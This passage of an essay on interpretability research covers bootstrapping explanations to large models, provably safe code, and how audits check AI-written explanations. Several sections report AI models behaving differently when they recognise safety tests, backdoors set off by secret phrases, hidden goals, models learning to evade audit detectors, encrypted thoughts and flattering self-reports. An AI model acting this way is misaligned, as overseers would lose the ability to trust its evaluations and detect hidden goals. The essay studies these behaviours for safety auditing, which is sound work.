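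This objection is strongest for networks without clear internal boundaries. Programmers can safely change one function in a large program without reading the rest if they know which values go in and out. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to keep its computations separate like this. Weight-sparse training limits the number of connections, which should help, but it doesn't guarantee such boundaries either. The same reader still wants ambitious research to continue, because its methods may carry over to very different systems.

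### The pragmatic case

Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that his team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others, and most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour it now considered important, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, measures progress on a practical task and tries the simplest methods first.

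Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When the researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found a serious problem with the tests without explaining how the model recognises them.

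The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of what the researchers saw. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but a fuller explanation would make it easier to rule out.

The team's view of how networks work is a more serious challenge to bootstrapping. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes networks as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team thinks past successes came from the legible part and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. If so, researchers with better tools might describe the legible part of larger and larger models but never fully explain one. The thousands of neurons that language models use for arithmetic fit this description fairly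 well.

Nanda's team also considers toy models, and even GPT-2 small, so far from today's leading models that researchers who start with them can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Induction heads are a good counterexample, since researchers found them in two-layer transformers and they turned out to matter well beyond those. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* reports that their discovery even led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But an induction head is a single mechanism, so this example shows that some knowledge carries over to larger models, but not whether whole programs do.

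The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is also a warning about how to measure each step. The team spent much of 2024 on them and, like other researchers, judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. Accuracy improved, but the team could not say what that meant for understanding. It learned more from predictions that could fail, such as that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. By and large, they didn't. If a bootstrapping programme relied on the wrong score, researchers could move on to larger and larger models without understanding any of them.

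The two positions differ less on what researchers should do than their names suggest. Nanda's team wants reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among many, and says it would welcome a complicated method if it demonstrably worked. One long-standing critic said the team's disappointment was entirely foreseeable. Another reader worried that researchers were giving up on deep scientific understanding, arguing that the most important breakthroughs rarely come from plans that have to produce results within ten years.

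### Code with a proof attached

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a way to avoid reading most of the code. AI systems would first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, as they do now during training. With help from AI, people would write a specification of what the final program must do. AI systems would then write the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof.

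In this plan, the program replaces the network, so it only has to match the network's useful abilities. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models far too messy inside to verify easily. They argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, which they can do because training adjusts their weights gradually. They expect ordinary software to run the learned algorithms just as efficiently.

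An AI system could write the program by putting its own knowledge into code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may require human-level general intelligence, in which case the method would come too late to make such systems safe. They therefore also suggest having a second AI system write the program, with full access to the first one's weights.

Proofs satisfy the first condition of the bootstrapping argument better than any other kind of check. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a 300-line Python program can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, in time proportional to the proof's length. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems may write the code and the proof but never the checker, so people can accept a proof without understanding it or trusting the system that wrote it.

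Dividing a proof into parts can also make it much easier to find. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the statement reached after step 20 is already known, each half has only 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million in total. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such division to work because people already write large programs as many small functions. A program extracted from a network might not divide as neatly.

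The plan requires a specification of what the program should do. This is easy to write for addition, but nobody knows how to write one for a good translation or a harmless conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The proof that the program meets its specification could also be too long to check, and the shorter proofs that Gross and colleagues tried generally guaranteed less.

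Above all, someone first has to obtain the program. Tegmark worked on MIPS, but its networks were tiny. According to *Opening the AI Black Box*, 16 of the benchmark's tasks needed a hidden state of one number, and the largest hidden state had 81. The researchers left much larger networks and fully automatic verification to future work.

### The amount of reading

Kundu measured 2.63 tokens per weight when weights are written as whole thousandths, so a billion weights would take about 2.6 billion tokens. A language model that could read a million tokens at a time would need 2,630 readings. A circuit might also connect weights from different readings, and there are about 3.5 million pairs to compare.

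These figures are based on an AI system reading every weight as text. Claude found induction heads by writing code instead, so understanding a model doesn't necessarily require processing that many tokens. But code can only search for patterns that someone has thought to describe, so finding an unfamiliar mechanism may still require reading many of the weights.

People would also have to read the resulting program, unless they relied on proofs or on other software. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program needs one line for every thousand weights and that a person can review 200 lines an hour. A model with a billion weights would then need a million lines, or two and a half years of full-time work. The time needed for a model a thousand times larger depends on how program length grows:

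| Growth of the program | Lines for a trillion weights | Full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the weights | 1 billion | 2,500 years |
| With the square root of the weights | about 32 million | about 80 years |
| No growth | 1 million | 2.5 years |

A team of 80 could finish the middle case in a year. Nobody has measured which kind of growth is realistic, because nobody has written a faithful program for a large language model. If most of the extra weights in a larger model store facts, the program's code might grow slowly while its tables grow quickly. If those weights store more heuristics, the code might grow nearly as fast as the model.

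Modular programs would reduce the reading further. If a million lines were divided into a thousand modules of equal size, and a question concerned only ten of them, a reviewer would have to read only 10,000 lines, which would take 50 hours. But the reviewer would need good evidence that the other 990 modules could not affect the answer. Formal methods could supply that evidence if each module had a precise description of its inputs and outputs. Without that evidence, the objection about hidden structure applies to programs as much as to weights.

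Some researchers would be satisfied with much less code. They want to write a sketch in Python, without training anything, that could hold a conversation. This would explain in principle how a machine can talk. Very small models that write simple children's stories would be a natural place to start. Other researchers doubt that an illuminating sketch exists and expect a vast collection of heuristics instead. Even if one exists, a general sketch wouldn't reveal what a particular model will do when asked for help with a crime.

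### How errors combine

Suppose an explanation consists of programs for a hundred components, and each is faithful on 99% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all hundred are right on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of inputs. The result depends heavily on how the errors overlap and on how many components an input uses:

| Assumption | Inputs on which every component used is right |
|---|---|
| All the components fail on the same inputs | 99% |
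| Errors are independent and each input uses ten components | 90% |
| Errors are independent and each input uses all hundred | 37% |
| No two components ever fail on the same input | 0% |

With a thousand independent components in use, the share of inputs on which all of them are right falls to about 0.004%. Each of a hundred components has to be right on about 99.99% of inputs for all of them to be right on 99%. Existing programs for language models are far less accurate than that. Programs for attention heads had an average overlap of at most 79% with the real attention patterns, though overlap is a different measure from accuracy.

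The 37% figure may still be too pessimistic about a model's answers, because it counts any error in any component as a failure of the whole explanation. Many errors are too small to change the model's answer, and some cancel out. A network can also compensate for damaged parts, which hides errors and improves the result of a replacement test without making the explanation more correct.

Researchers therefore have to test the assembled explanation as well as its parts, as Palumbo and colleagues did with the logic solver. If researchers could prove that each component meets its description on every input, there would be no error rates to multiply. They would still have to prove that the descriptions together imply what people want to know about the whole model.

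### Checking what an AI system wrote

AI systems can already write far more explanations than people can read. Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, and the description is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. No person has to be involved, but if the two models share a misconception, the score may not reveal it.

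Barez and colleagues list several ways such automation can go wrong. A single model may repeat the same mistake in every explanation it writes, whereas a group of people would make different ones. Language models may report mainly positive results or give the answers researchers seem to want, and people tend to trust output that looks rigorous. The risk most relevant to bootstrapping is a feedback loop in which researchers use explanations to improve a model, then use that model to write more explanations. Early errors can then reinforce themselves while the scores keep rising.

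Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks had flagged. This works well for common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 100 out of 10,000 explanations are wrong, a sample of 500 will contain about five of them. If ten are wrong, the sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and if only one is wrong, the chance is 5%. That one could be the explanation that matters most, such as one that makes a feature sound harmless when it actually makes the model deceive people.

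They also suggest generating each explanation several times with different models, testing some explanations by intervening on the network, and planting features designed to mislead the procedure. Planted features are especially useful because the auditors know the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly want a large collection of networks trained on the output of known programs. However, a network trained on sorted lists may have found its own way of sorting, so the original program can reliably be used to check what the network computes, but not how it does so.

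Reviewing a random sample of explanations doesn't help if experts can't follow them. Experts can still test an explanation's predictions, as Gao and his colleagues did when they predicted that a sparse model would misread very long lists. But random tests easily miss rare failures, and a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Under ARC's approach, researchers would check the estimation algorithm that ARC hopes to find instead of checking each explanation, and nobody would need to read the algorithm's steps. They could test it on many networks that fail on about one in a thousand inputs, a rate they can also measure by sampling. They would then rely on it to estimate failure rates of one in a billion, which are impractical to measure by sampling. This is also a kind of bootstrapping, and it assumes that an algorithm that is accurate for common failures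 stays accurate for rare ones.

Researchers can also practice for AI systems that are too advanced for them to judge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests an exercise in which they are not allowed to look at a model's outputs and can only show them to a weaker model. Afterwards, they can look at the outputs to find out how often the weaker model misled them.

### Audits with partial explanations

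An auditor looking for a particular problem may not need a complete explanation of a model. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who had not been told the goal tried to find it. Nanda's team values such exercises because they test whether people have understood something about a model. However, it notes that the auditing teams could succeed partly by searching the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents.

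Partial explanations are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an explanation is faithful on 99% of ordinary text, but the model has a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a secret phrase sets off. Ordinary text doesn't contain the phrase, so even a higher score on that text wouldn't show whether the backdoor exists. An auditor would have to search for triggers, or show that the unexplained part of the model cannot produce the behaviour.

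If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector used in audits, the model may also learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. In a comment on Gao's post, a supporter of ambitious research argued that fuller understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem and might be harder to evade. Another commenter warned that, in the worst case, an AI system could encrypt its thoughts so that an observer couldn't read them.

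Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods, including probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. A portfolio is more reliable when its methods fail independently. If three such methods each miss a hidden goal 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the same ways of hiding a goal defeat all three, they miss it 20% of the time, as often as one method alone. Auditors therefore need to know whether their methods fail for the same reasons, and they can test this on models with planted goals before relying on the combination.
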